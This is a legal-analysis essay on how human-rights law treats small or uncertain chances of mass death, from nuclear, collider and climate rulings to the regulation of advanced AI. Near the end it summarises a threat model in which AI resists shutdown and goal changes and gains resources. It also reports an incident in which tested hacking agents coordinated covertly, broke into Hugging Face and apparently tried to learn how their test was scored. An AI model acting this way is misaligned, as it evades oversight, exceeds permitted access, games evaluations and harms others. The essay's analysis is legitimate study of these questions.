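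The applicants argued that climate change was exceptional, but the judges feared that the applicants' approach would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) agrees that the ruling was consistent with earlier cases and that the alternative could have brought climate claims to the Court from every continent. But it argues that the result was not inevitable, because the Grand Chamber does not normally take cases that are bound to fail. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) criticises the ruling for leaving a gap in protection and for differing from the approach of the Inter-American Court and the children's rights committee.

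The fear of unlimited claims is reasonable for greenhouse gases, which every country emits and which affect everyone. It is less convincing for a single chemical plant beside a border, where the source and likely victims are easy to identify. But the Court's rule makes no exception for such a plant, and the exceptions the Court has recognised involve something closer to an attack. For example, in *Carter v. Russia* (2021) it held Russia responsible for the agents who poisoned Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in London.

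*Duarte Agostinho* does not settle what the Covenant requires. All members of the Council of Europe are parties to the Covenant, so a government that has no obligations to foreigners under the European Convention may still have some under paragraph 22 of the General Comment. But those foreigners would be relying on the Committee's views, without a court judgment that binds the state.

The United States rejects any duty under the Covenant to people outside a state's territory. Article 2 covers individuals within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction", and since 1995 the American government has insisted that a person must meet both conditions. It repeated this position when it commented on the draft of General Comment 36. On its reading, an American company or laboratory could endanger people in Mexico without engaging their rights under the Covenant, because those people are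 outside American territory.

The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, proposed adding the reference to territory so that states would not have to legislate for people in countries they were occupying, such as Germany and Japan. But not wanting to legislate for occupied Germany does not imply that a state may kill people there. In 1981, after Uruguayan agents had abducted a man in Argentina, the Committee called it unconscionable to let a state do abroad what it may not do at home. The International Court of Justice held in 2004 that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded in a 2010 memorandum that the strict American reading was not the best one, though the government did not adopt his view.

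The American objection is therefore weak as a complete bar. It is stronger against the Committee's impact test, because the 1981 and 2004 cases involved abduction and military occupation, in which a state had people or territory in its power. Neither case establishes that a factory brings everyone downwind within the state's jurisdiction.

The dispute over jurisdiction may matter less for the largest dangers. A pandemic or reactor accident that could kill people worldwide would also threaten people in the country where it began, who are within that state's jurisdiction on every view, including the American one. The state must exercise due diligence to protect them, and the same locks, inspections and licences would usually protect foreigners too. Jurisdiction becomes critical when a state can move the danger elsewhere, for instance by testing a weapon on a distant island or letting its companies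 do their riskiest work in a country with weaker rules.

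## How does the law treat a small or unknown chance of mass death?

The rubbish tip at Ümraniye was likely to explode sooner or later, but it threatened only the slum below it. Some technologies, by contrast, will almost certainly kill nobody this year, but an accident could kill millions of people, and experts may be unable to say how likely that is. Human-rights courts have usually asked how likely a disaster is and how soon it could happen, and have paid much less attention to how many people it would kill.

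In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), ten neighbours of the Mühleberg nuclear power station lost at the European Court of Human Rights because they could not show that they personally faced a specific and imminent danger. They had argued that the station had irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government had received more than 28,000 objections to the station's new operating licence and rejected them all, and no court had reviewed its decision.

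The Court accepted unanimously that the ten were victims, and agreed that Swiss law gave them a right to protection from nuclear risks. But the majority thought neither the danger nor the proposed remedies were probable enough for the licence to affect that right directly. This reasoning is close to circular, because the neighbours wanted a court to examine how probable an accident was. They had some evidence of a specific danger. The authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people in the zone nearest the station, which suggests officials were planning for accidents that would leave no time to hand out tablets there.

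The imminence requirement also works poorly for reactors, because if the chance of a serious accident is the same every year, the accident is not imminent until it has started. Judge Pettiti, in a dissent that six colleagues joined, wanted the Court to strengthen the precautionary principle instead. The Court kept its test three years later in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (summarised by UNEP, the United Nations environment agency), which concerned another Swiss nuclear plant. Both cases were about access to a court, so neither decided whether a small chance of a nuclear disaster engages the right to life.

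### The end of the world in Karlsruhe

In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court answered that question for an even larger disaster. The complaint concerned CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which was starting up its Large Hadron Collider. This 27-kilometre ring was built to collide protons at higher energies than any laboratory had reached before. Some theories of gravity imply that such collisions could create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of them might grow until it destroyed the Earth, perhaps in less than five years. She wanted the government of Germany, a CERN member, to press the laboratory to stay within the energies that older machines had used.

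Most physicists thought the collider was safe, for several independent reasons. Any black hole would probably evaporate at once. Even if one didn't, the Earth has survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays in the atmosphere throughout its history. If tiny black holes could destroy planets and stars, very dense stars such as white dwarfs would not exist.

The court refused to hear the complaint but explained what the right to life requires when science creates the danger. The more people a danger could kill, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. The state must have grounds in current science and technology to treat an "apocalyptic" result of a scientific project as practically impossible. If scientists seriously discuss a route to catastrophe, or cannot completely exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any participation of its own in the project.

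These are some of the strongest statements any court has made about dangerous research. They apply to basic science, even when no weapon or product is planned, and they include a duty to stop as well as a duty to be careful. But a panel of three judges made them while rejecting a complaint, so they were not needed for the result, and they don't bind anyone outside Germany.

The complaint failed because the woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about," in the translation given by the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Some of the physical effects she relied on had never appeared in a scientific publication. Even the few scientists who shared her concern claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most of their colleagues thought the models had been refuted. The BVerfG would not let the size of the feared disaster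 make up for the missing explanation, reasoning that otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

An American court dismissed a similar lawsuit by a Spanish journalist and Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer. The judge found no "credible threat of harm" and added that the United States did not control the collider (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

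The German court's test is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the government. Judges check whether officials have gathered the available knowledge and assessed the risk responsibly, but do not settle the scientific dispute themselves. The court also let officials rely on well-tested science, although it acknowledged that any scientific theory may be wrong.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), explain why that possibility matters so much when a calculated risk is tiny. The full probability of a disaster has two parts:

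P(disaster) = P(disaster if the safety argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. These numbers are invented, and several independent safety arguments, like those for the collider, are much less likely to share a mistake. But a judge who hears that a risk is one in a billion should ask how often such calculations are wrong.

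### Residual risk

The 2010 ruling drew on BVerfG's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which concerned a prototype fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more plutonium than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site at Kalkar challenged the first construction permit. A regional court thought Parliament should have set more specific rules for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

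The BVerfG upheld the law but accepted that licensing the reactor engaged the right to life. It reasoned, in a passage it still cited in 2010, that the consequences of a nuclear accident were so grave that even a remote probability of one triggered the state's duty of protection. The law met that duty because it allowed a licence only if the builder took every precaution that current science and technology required. The court read this as demanding the best possible protection, with the acceptable probability of an accident falling as the possible harm rises.

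The residual risk is the risk that remains after all those precautions. The court held that nobody can exclude it with absolute certainty, and that a state that tried would have to ban almost every technology. It concluded that citizens must accept dangers beyond the limits of what it called practical reason. The court gave no figure for the residual risk, and it left officials to decide which risks count as residual and to keep adjusting the safeguards as knowledge improved.

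This is the opposite of the approach in *Balmer-Schafroth*. The Swiss neighbours had to show that an accident was imminent to be entitled to a hearing under the Convention, whereas the German farmer's right applied before the reactor was built. The two courts might still have reached the same result on a well-run plant, because the German court allows a licence once the remaining risk is small enough. But a German government must justify that licence under the right to life.

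The court also dealt with the fact that Kalkar was only a prototype. Building it did not commit Germany to using breeder reactors on a large scale, and Parliament would not have to take that decision until the 1990s at the earliest. The judges therefore refused to speculate about a future plutonium economy, but said that every part of the state must try to recognise possible dangers in time, and that Parliament would have to act again if they became probable. This helps a government that wants to build something experimental, as long as it really can still change its mind later. (The reactor never operated, and its site is now an amusement park.)

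The main difference between Kalkar and the collider is that everyone in the Kalkar dispute accepted that plutonium could kill, and they argued about whether engineers could contain it. At CERN, people disputed whether the danger existed. A person who fears a new technology is therefore in a much better legal position once specialists accept that it has a dangerous capability, even if they disagree about the chance of an accident.

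### Ten to fifteen years

Climate cases raise a different difficulty because the harm is fairly certain but much of it is years away. Ioane Teitiota's complaint against New Zealand, which had sent him back to Kiribati, included evidence that the islands might become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years. The UN Human Rights Committee (2020) accepted that people may have a claim before their country is under water, because living conditions could become incompatible with a life of dignity well before then. But it thought ten to fifteen years left time for Kiribati, with help from other countries, to protect its population.

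Two members dissented. According to GI-ESCR, a human-rights organisation, Vasilka Sancin thought the state should have had to show that Teitiota would have safe drinking water, given warnings that Kiribati had not carried out its water policies. Duncan Laki Muhumuza thought the danger was already real, personal and reasonably foreseeable, and argued that the Committee should not wait for deaths to become frequent before finding the risk high enough.

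*Daniel Billy v. Australia* was a better test of the duty to protect life, because nobody was being deported. Eight adults living on low-lying Australian islands in the Torres Strait complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, on behalf of themselves and six children, that Australia had done too little to cut its emissions or to protect their homes from the sea. In July 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture as a minority, but not their right to life (UN Human Rights Committee, 2023).

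The majority gave two reasons. First, Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that it found no "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" to the islanders' lives and thought most of their evidence concerned the danger to their culture. ESCR-Net's *Daniel Billy et al. vs. Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)* describes the threshold as physical endangerment or extreme precarity that could threaten life. Second, the majority pointed to the sea defences Australia was building and the ten to fifteen years that remained. *Daniel Billy and Others v Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*, a case note, says the majority reasoned that Australia still had time to save the islanders' lives, if necessary by moving them elsewhere.

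The possibility of relocation explains much of the result. Moving a family off a sinking island can save their lives but not their home or a culture tied to that island, so Australia's delay had already harmed those interests. The same reasoning would not help a government whose laboratory might start a pandemic, because there may be nowhere safe to move people and very little time to move them.

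The library record of the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2022) shows that several members disagreed with the majority about the right to life. Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Sancin objected that the majority had borrowed its threshold from *Teitiota*, a deportation case. This is a good objection, because in a deportation case the Committee asks what will happen to one person in another country, and it usually defers to the state's own assessment. Neither practice suits a complaint that a state is failing to protect people in its own territory.

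Even on the majority's view, the remaining time counts in a state's favour only because the state can use it, for example to build defences or plan a move. A government that let those years pass without doing either could hardly rely on them again.

The European Court of Human Rights set out its own test in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that weak climate policies exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The Court said the right to life applies to such a complaint if there is a "real and imminent" risk. A real risk is a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, and an imminent one is close to the person in place and time. The Court did not decide whether the women met this test. It found instead, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right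 to private and family life because it had no adequate plan for cutting its emissions.

None of the four individual women won. The Court held that an individual must show an especially intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection, since otherwise nearly anyone could complain. But it let the association bring the case on behalf of people whose lives or health might suffer, without requiring any of its members to qualify as a victim. An association can therefore bring a case about a danger shared by the whole population even when no individual can. The judges justified this exception by the special features of climate change, so it may not extend to dangerous technologies.

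### Harm that nobody can trace

Uncertainty can also concern how an existing hazard affects people. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a father and son lived close to a gold-processing plant at Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide. In January 2000 a dam there broke and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water into rivers. The son had asthma, but the European Court found no proof that the plant had made it worse. It still held that Romania had violated their right to private and family life, because the authorities had failed to assess a serious and substantial risk properly or to inform nearby residents. The judges relied expressly on the precautionary principle and on a 1993 official study that had already identified dangers at the site.

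*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) extended this approach to the right to life. The case concerned criminal waste-dumping near Naples, in an area of about 2.9 million people. The Court required a sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life, much the same wording as in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. It considered the risk imminent because the applicants had been living with the pollution for years. It relied on precaution to explain why medical uncertainty about particular applicants did not release the authorities from their duty.

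Precaution played only a limited role in these two cases. The cyanide and the burning waste were already present, and the uncertainty was about how much harm they had caused. Neither judgment establishes that a state must act when it is uncertain whether a dangerous thing will ever exist or escape. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court also rejected complaints from people who lived outside the municipalities Italy had officially listed as affected, so where applicants lived still mattered a great deal.

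### The 2025 climate opinions

Two advisory opinions from the summer of 2025 gave more weight to the scale of possible harm. In Advisory Opinion OC-32/25, requested by Chile and Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states must exercise enhanced due diligence on climate change because the danger is so grave. It also declared, by four votes to three, that international law absolutely forbids human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the natural systems on which life depends. The court classed this prohibition as *jus cogens*, a rule that no treaty can override. The majority reasoned that every other right depends on the conditions that make life possible.

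That argument concerns humanity as a whole, and its logic is not limited to greenhouse gases. A pandemic or nuclear winter could also destroy the conditions on which other rights depend. But the Court was writing about the environment, three of its seven judges rejected the rule, and few states have accepted anything like it.

The International Court of Justice was more cautious in its unanimous opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that customary law obliges every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. When assessing a risk, states must consider both the probability and severity of harm, and should not delay prevention because of scientific uncertainty. The Court accepted that climate change may impair the right to life, but based most of the detailed duties on environmental law.

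The International Law Commission had adopted a similar idea in 2001, in its articles on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities. It defined risk to include a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The definition covers harm to people, property and the environment. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but the articles are probably the clearest international text for treating a small chance of mass death as a legal matter in its own right.

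Both climate opinions are good authority for acting early, but less so for acting on a slight chance, because they concern a danger that scientists consider well established. The table compares how all these rulings treat probability, timing and scale.

| Ruling | Right or duty | How likely must the harm be? | How soon? | Does the number of people matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kalkar* (1978) | Life | A remote probability is enough | No limit | Yes, it lowers the required probability |
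| CERN complaint (2010) | Life | Catastrophe must be practically impossible, but a complainant must explain how it could happen | No limit | Yes, as in *Kalkar* |
| *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997) | Access to a court | Probable enough to affect the applicant directly | Imminent | No |
| *Tătar* (2009) | Private and family life | Serious and substantial risk, without proof of illness | Hazard already present | No |
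| *Teitiota* (decided 2019) | Life, in deportation | Real and personal risk | Ten to fifteen years was too distant | Only if general conditions are extreme |
| *Billy* (2022) | Life | Real and reasonably foreseeable risk | Ten to fifteen years was too distant | No |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | Life, left undecided | Serious, genuine and ascertainable threat | Imminent | It makes individual complaints harder, but an association may sue |
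| *Cannavacciuolo* (2025) | Life | As above, without proof of individual harm | Imminent, because people were already exposed | Only residents of the affected area may complain |
| Inter-American opinion (2025) | Several rights, including life | Best available science, with precaution | No limit | Yes, gravity raises the standard of care |
| International Court opinion (2025) | Prevention of environmental harm | Probability and severity together | No limit | Yes, as part of severity |

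### Does precaution apply outside environmental law?

States adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle requires some evidence of a serious threat, so it does not call for action against every imaginable danger.

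General Comment 36 mentions the precautionary principle once, in paragraph 62, which is about the environment. There the Human Rights Committee describes environmental damage and climate change as among the most serious threats to the right to life of present and future generations. It says that states' obligations under environmental law should inform the content of article 6, and that states should therefore, among other things, assess the environmental impact of major activities, consult other countries, give people information about hazards and "pay due regard to the precautionary approach."

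A government could argue that this leaves precaution out of the rest of article 6. The Committee introduced the principle through environmental law, where states had already accepted versions of it, and did not repeat it in the paragraphs on private companies or weapons. The terms "should" and "due regard" are also mild.

Druzin and colleagues, by contrast, argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that covers any threat to humanity's existence. They conclude that the right to life obliges states to act on such threats before the science is certain. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope.

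A wider principle has some support. European Union courts have applied precaution to public health as well as the environment. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the court upheld a ban on feeding a certain antibiotic to farm animals, although scientists had not established that resistance would pass from the animals to people. The court also said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough, a limit much like the one the German judges later applied to the collider. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 extends precaution to genetically modified organisms, including viruses, that cross borders.

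The European Union's treaties provide for precaution, but other legal systems have been more doubtful. In 1998, ruling on a challenge by the United States and Canada to Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body found it "less than clear" that states had accepted precaution as general or customary law. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay, where the mill stood.

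Druzin and colleagues probably claim more than current law supports, but they may not need to, because article 6 already covers threats that a state should have known about. The precautionary principle would add most when experts are still divided after a proper investigation. The ordinary duty already requires the state to do what is reasonable then, and the principle would also require it not to treat the disagreement as a reason to wait.

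### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because most decisions carry risks whichever option is chosen. If a government bans experiments on flu viruses because one might escape, it may delay a vaccine and let people die in a natural epidemic. A rule against taking serious risks would forbid both the experiments and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they can easily imagine a vivid accident but struggle to identify the patients who never receive a new treatment.

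This is a strong objection to the slogan "better safe than sorry", but a weaker one to the Rio version, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Courts have also mostly used precaution to require cheap steps such as studies, warnings and inspections, which seldom create large risks of their own.

Sunstein himself makes an exception for extreme disasters to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. In those cases, he thinks it may be rational to follow the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the worst outcome of one policy is a pandemic that kills a billion people, and the worst outcome of the alternative is a five-year delay to a useful drug. Maximin favours the alternative, and applying it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the pandemic is.

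He attaches conditions to the exception. The government must count what the precaution costs, and it should not apply maximin if the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe. It should also use any probabilities it has. If scientists can show that the chance of a disaster is one in a trillion, preparing for it as though it were certain would waste money that could save lives elsewhere. These conditions fit the law fairly well, since General Comment 36 does not require states to accept disproportionate burdens. A burden disproportionate to a small hazard may also be reasonable for a vast one.

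### One person's risk and everyone's

An invented example makes the choice between these tests easier to see. Suppose a government approves a project that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million of the world's 8 billion people, and that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. The average number of deaths is:

1/10,000 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 a year

Each person's yearly chance of being killed is:

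1/10,000 × 100,000,000/8,000,000,000 = 1/800,000

In almost every year, the project kills nobody. The average of 10,000 deaths comes from a very small chance of an enormous number. Over an 80-year lifetime, the chance that the disaster happens is just under 1 in 125.

An individual could not easily bring a complaint about this project under most of the tests in the table. A risk of 1 in 800,000 is about one-fortieth of the yearly risk of dying in a road accident in the European Union. It is not personal, because everyone shares it, and it is never imminent. The Human Rights Committee would probably find that no complainant is a victim, as it did when Dutch opponents of cruise missiles brought their complaint.

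A test based on the whole population gives the opposite answer. The project might kill 100 million people once in 10,000 years, which averages 10,000 deaths a year, and a factory that killed that many every year would be intolerable. Safety regulators already use both kinds of test. Britain's health and safety regulator has treated 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial site may normally impose on a member of the public, and the project's risk to each person is one-eightieth of that. Dutch planning guidelines have also set limits on how often accidents may kill many people at once. An accident at a chemical site that killed ten people was to happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that killed a hundred no more than once in 10 million years. The project would exceed those limits by an enormous margin.

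The two answers differ because each person's risk is the average number of deaths divided by the number of people in danger. If the same project endangered only one country of 100 million people, and would kill all of them if disaster struck, the average would still be 10,000 deaths a year, but each inhabitant's risk would rise to 1 in 10,000. On an individual test, the danger therefore looks eighty times smaller when it is spread over the whole world, even though the average number of deaths is the same.

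There are still good reasons for the individual test. Human rights belong to individuals, and a court that looked only at totals might allow a state to expose a small village to great danger because the expected number of deaths was low. If a cracked dam has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one farmer who lives below it, the expected number of deaths is only 0.1 a year, but the state plainly owes him protection, and the *Osman* test is meant to protect people in his position.

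Counting expected deaths across a population can also make almost any warning look important. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people equals eight expected deaths, and anyone can claim that something carries such a chance. A population test therefore needs a way to exclude invented dangers. The German court's requirement of a coherent scientific account does this better than a requirement of imminence, which also excludes real dangers.

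The wording of article 6 allows both tests. General Comment 36 does not require a foreseeable threat to be larger for one person than for another. The individual test comes mainly from the rules on who may complain, so the Committee could ask about the total risk when it reviews a state's report.

The German court's decision shows that judges can also consider scale in an individual's case. The court did not object that the woman in Zurich was in no more danger than anybody else. If she had given a sound account of how the collider might destroy the Earth, with even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, Germany could not have called the disaster practically impossible. As a member of CERN, it would have had to stop taking part.

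## Does the reasoning extend to developing advanced AI?

The German court could dismiss the complaint about the collider partly because hardly any physicist shared the fear behind it. By contrast, some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say publicly that these systems could kill everyone, while other specialists find the idea far-fetched. Lawyers who want to apply the right to life to AI development have three main arguments, which support very different conclusions about what a state must do.

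### AI compared with weapons of mass destruction

The boldest argument relies on paragraph 66 of General Comment 36:

1. The Human Rights Committee condemns weapons of mass destruction because they kill indiscriminately and on a catastrophic scale.
2. Advanced AI could also kill indiscriminately on that scale.
3. The reason for the condemnation is the scale of the killing, and it does not matter whether the cause is a weapon.
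4. States must therefore refrain from developing advanced AI.

The second premise may be true, but the third has little support in the text. The Committee wrote about weapons "of a nature to cause" destruction on that scale. A nuclear warhead has no other function, whereas an AI model that might contribute to a disaster also has ordinary uses, such as translating letters and writing software.

The conclusion would not follow even if the third premise were right. The Committee condemned the threat and use of these weapons outright, but it tied the duty not to develop them to each state's other international obligations. No treaty forbids a state to develop AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on the subject, only requires its parties to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. The comparison therefore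 supports only a rule against killing huge numbers of people with AI, which nobody disputes. To find that the right to life forbids developing AI, the Committee would have to go further than it did for nuclear weapons.

Paragraph 66 is more useful where AI could help someone obtain one of the weapons it covers. It directs states to prevent non-state actors from acquiring them. If a model could guide a terrorist group through making a dangerous virus, the state's duty would cover the model because of the virus. The phrase about international obligations strengthens this argument, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone make such weapons, and in 2004 the Security Council required every state to adopt laws against non-state actors who try to make them. A state could meet this duty by controlling what models will explain and who can obtain an unrestricted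 copy.

Paragraph 66 also requires protection against accidental use. According to a Turkish news report, *BM Komiseri Türk'ten yapay zeka riskleriyle mücadele için acil ve anlamlı eylem*, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, has warned that AI is eroding the safeguards against launching weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear-armed state that used AI to interpret radar warnings would therefore have to guard against false alarms, whatever the Committee thinks about AI in general.

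### AI for armed forces

An argument about military AI can use paragraph 65 almost word for word:

1. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, must always consider its impact on the right to life.
2. Some AI systems are weapons, or means or methods of warfare.
3. The state must therefore consider the right to life from its first study of such a system.

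This argument is sound if one accepts the Committee's authority, but its scope is narrow. It applies to a state studying a weapon, not to a company training a general-purpose model for ordinary customers. The duty begins when a defence ministry asks whether the model could help to choose targets, or pays for a military version. By then the model usually exists, and the ministry can decide only how to use it. The argument covers the original training only if the armed forces commissioned it.

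In practice, the paragraph requires the ministry to carry out a proper assessment before committing itself. The ministry should repeat the assessment when the supplier updates the model, because a new version may make different mistakes. The Committee sets a stricter standard for autonomous weapons, which states should not develop and field until someone has shown that their use would be lawful.

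Türk wants a stricter rule than paragraph 65, which would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon that met the Committee's condition. In his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, transcribed in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026), he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. He said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too.

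### AI as a dangerous activity

For civilian AI, the best argument treats development as courts have treated reservoirs and rubbish tips:

1. States must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies.
2. The development of advanced AI is such a threat.
3. Governments could reduce the danger without imposing a disproportionate burden.
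4. A state must therefore take those measures when companies develop advanced AI on its territory.

The first premise has the most legal support of any in the three arguments, because the Committee has both stated it in a general comment and applied it to private farms in Paraguay. The third premise is easy to accept for precautions that impose a small burden. Requiring a company to report serious accidents is a very light burden, and requiring it to let outside experts test its models is only somewhat heavier. Requiring a licence for the largest training runs would be a heavier burden still, but governments already license power stations and drug factories, and this is widely accepted.

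A complete halt is much harder to justify, because it would delay any benefits of the technology and companies in other countries might carry on with less care. A state would have to stop a particular project only if no available safeguard reduced the danger to a tolerable level. The argument therefore supports regulation, up to licensing, but not a general ban.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Druzin and colleagues try to make it easier to satisfy by adding the precautionary principle.

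### The argument from precaution

They need precaution because the *Osman* test requires authorities to act on a "real and immediate" risk to life, and they accept that nobody can yet show such a risk of human extinction by AI. Their main fear is an AI system that becomes more intelligent than people and escapes human control. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gains resources and prevents people from changing its instructions, so a badly chosen goal could bring a very capable system into conflict with humanity even without malice. They say that experts disagree about the probability of such a disaster but generally agree that it is above zero.

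Druzin and colleagues base their wide reading of precaution on its spread from environmental law to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Their most helpful authority is a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Private contractors may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors them. The chamber held that the sponsoring state must exercise due diligence even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The sponsoring state, like a government that hosts an AI company, supervises a private firm in a new activity whose effects nobody fully understands.

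They go beyond this general principle and invoke the right to life because human-rights law already has bodies that review states and hear complaints, whereas it is hard to find an international court that could apply precaution to AI in other areas of law. They also quote Yuval Shany, who told the Committee that states must deal with the causes of a violation, since waiting until the last minute would be like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted.

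The article acknowledges that AI companies have no direct legal obligations under international human-rights law, but state programmes do. If officials cannot design a system that respects the right to life, they must consider whether the programme is compatible with that right at all. Human-rights law applies to private companies only through the state's positive obligation. The article says that states must keep assessing the risks and must regulate the work from licensing to supervision, as the European Court requires for dangerous industries. It leaves the details of those regulations to later research.

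Several steps in the argument are weak, starting with the move from environmental law to AI. The article's own footnotes cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst's view that, in general international law, precaution applies only to the environment.

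The article also makes the human-rights cases sound more precautionary than they were. It cites the rubbish tip at Ümraniye and the reservoir at Vladivostok to support a duty to deal with dangers before they cause harm, but both disasters had happened before the Court ruled. It mentions that in the Torres Strait case the Committee considered a threat ten to fifteen years away, but the Committee treated that interval as a reason for finding no violation of the right to life.

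Its treatment of proportionality is also unconvincing. Druzin and colleagues say that no legitimate aim could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction. That is true, but a government that lets a company train a new model accepts an uncertain danger in return for an uncertain benefit. Whether this is proportionate depends on the size of both.

The article also conflates two surveys of expert opinion. It says that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more. In that survey, specialists in language processing said only whether they found such a catastrophe plausible. The 10 per cent figure comes from a different survey of AI researchers, roughly half of whom gave at least those odds of an extremely bad outcome.

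### Is the threat reasonably foreseeable?

Advocates have built a case against the United States that relies little on precaution. They start with a 2023 plan for AI research, in which the White House wrote that "long-term risks remain, including the existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. Advocates argue that the government therefore knew of the danger and could have regulated the work as states regulate other hazards, so its failure to do so violates article 6. One version of the argument dates the duty to regulate from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AGI seem much more realistic to the public.

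The White House sentence remains useful evidence after a change of president, because the party to the Covenant is the United States, not a particular administration. But the argument requires showing that officials had good grounds to expect the danger, and mentioning it in a research plan does not show that. Governments also plan for unlikely events such as asteroid strikes.

The developers' own warnings are more specific. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from the company, warning that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that another Anthropic employee, who stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within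 ten years at more than 10 per cent.

Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, so a government should take notice when their staff warn about them. But it should not take every figure they give at face value, because AI firms can benefit from making their products sound powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more than the firms that asked for them.

Independent forecasts vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good forecasting record, put it at about 0.4 per cent. For AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent.

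Even the sceptics' answer is alarming if taken literally, because a 2 per cent chance of killing 800 million people is an average of 16 million deaths, or about 200,000 a year until 2100. But these forecasts are educated guesses about something that has never happened, and the forecasters failed to persuade each other even after months of discussion. The European Court said in *L.C.B.* that Britain would have had to act if a danger to the applicant had appeared likely, and extinction is not likely in the ordinary sense on any group's median forecast.

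A serious expert dispute about the dangers of AI is enough to require a state to investigate, and to obtain information that only the companies have. If one engineer said that a dam was about to fail and another said it was sound, the government would not have to evacuate the valley that afternoon, but it would be negligent not to send someone to look. The German court's ruling on the collider would require the state to do more, since scientists seriously discuss how AI could cause a catastrophe and have published coherent accounts of it, but few courts would follow the ruling that far.

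The premise is much easier to defend if the threat is smaller than extinction. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human help.)

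METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

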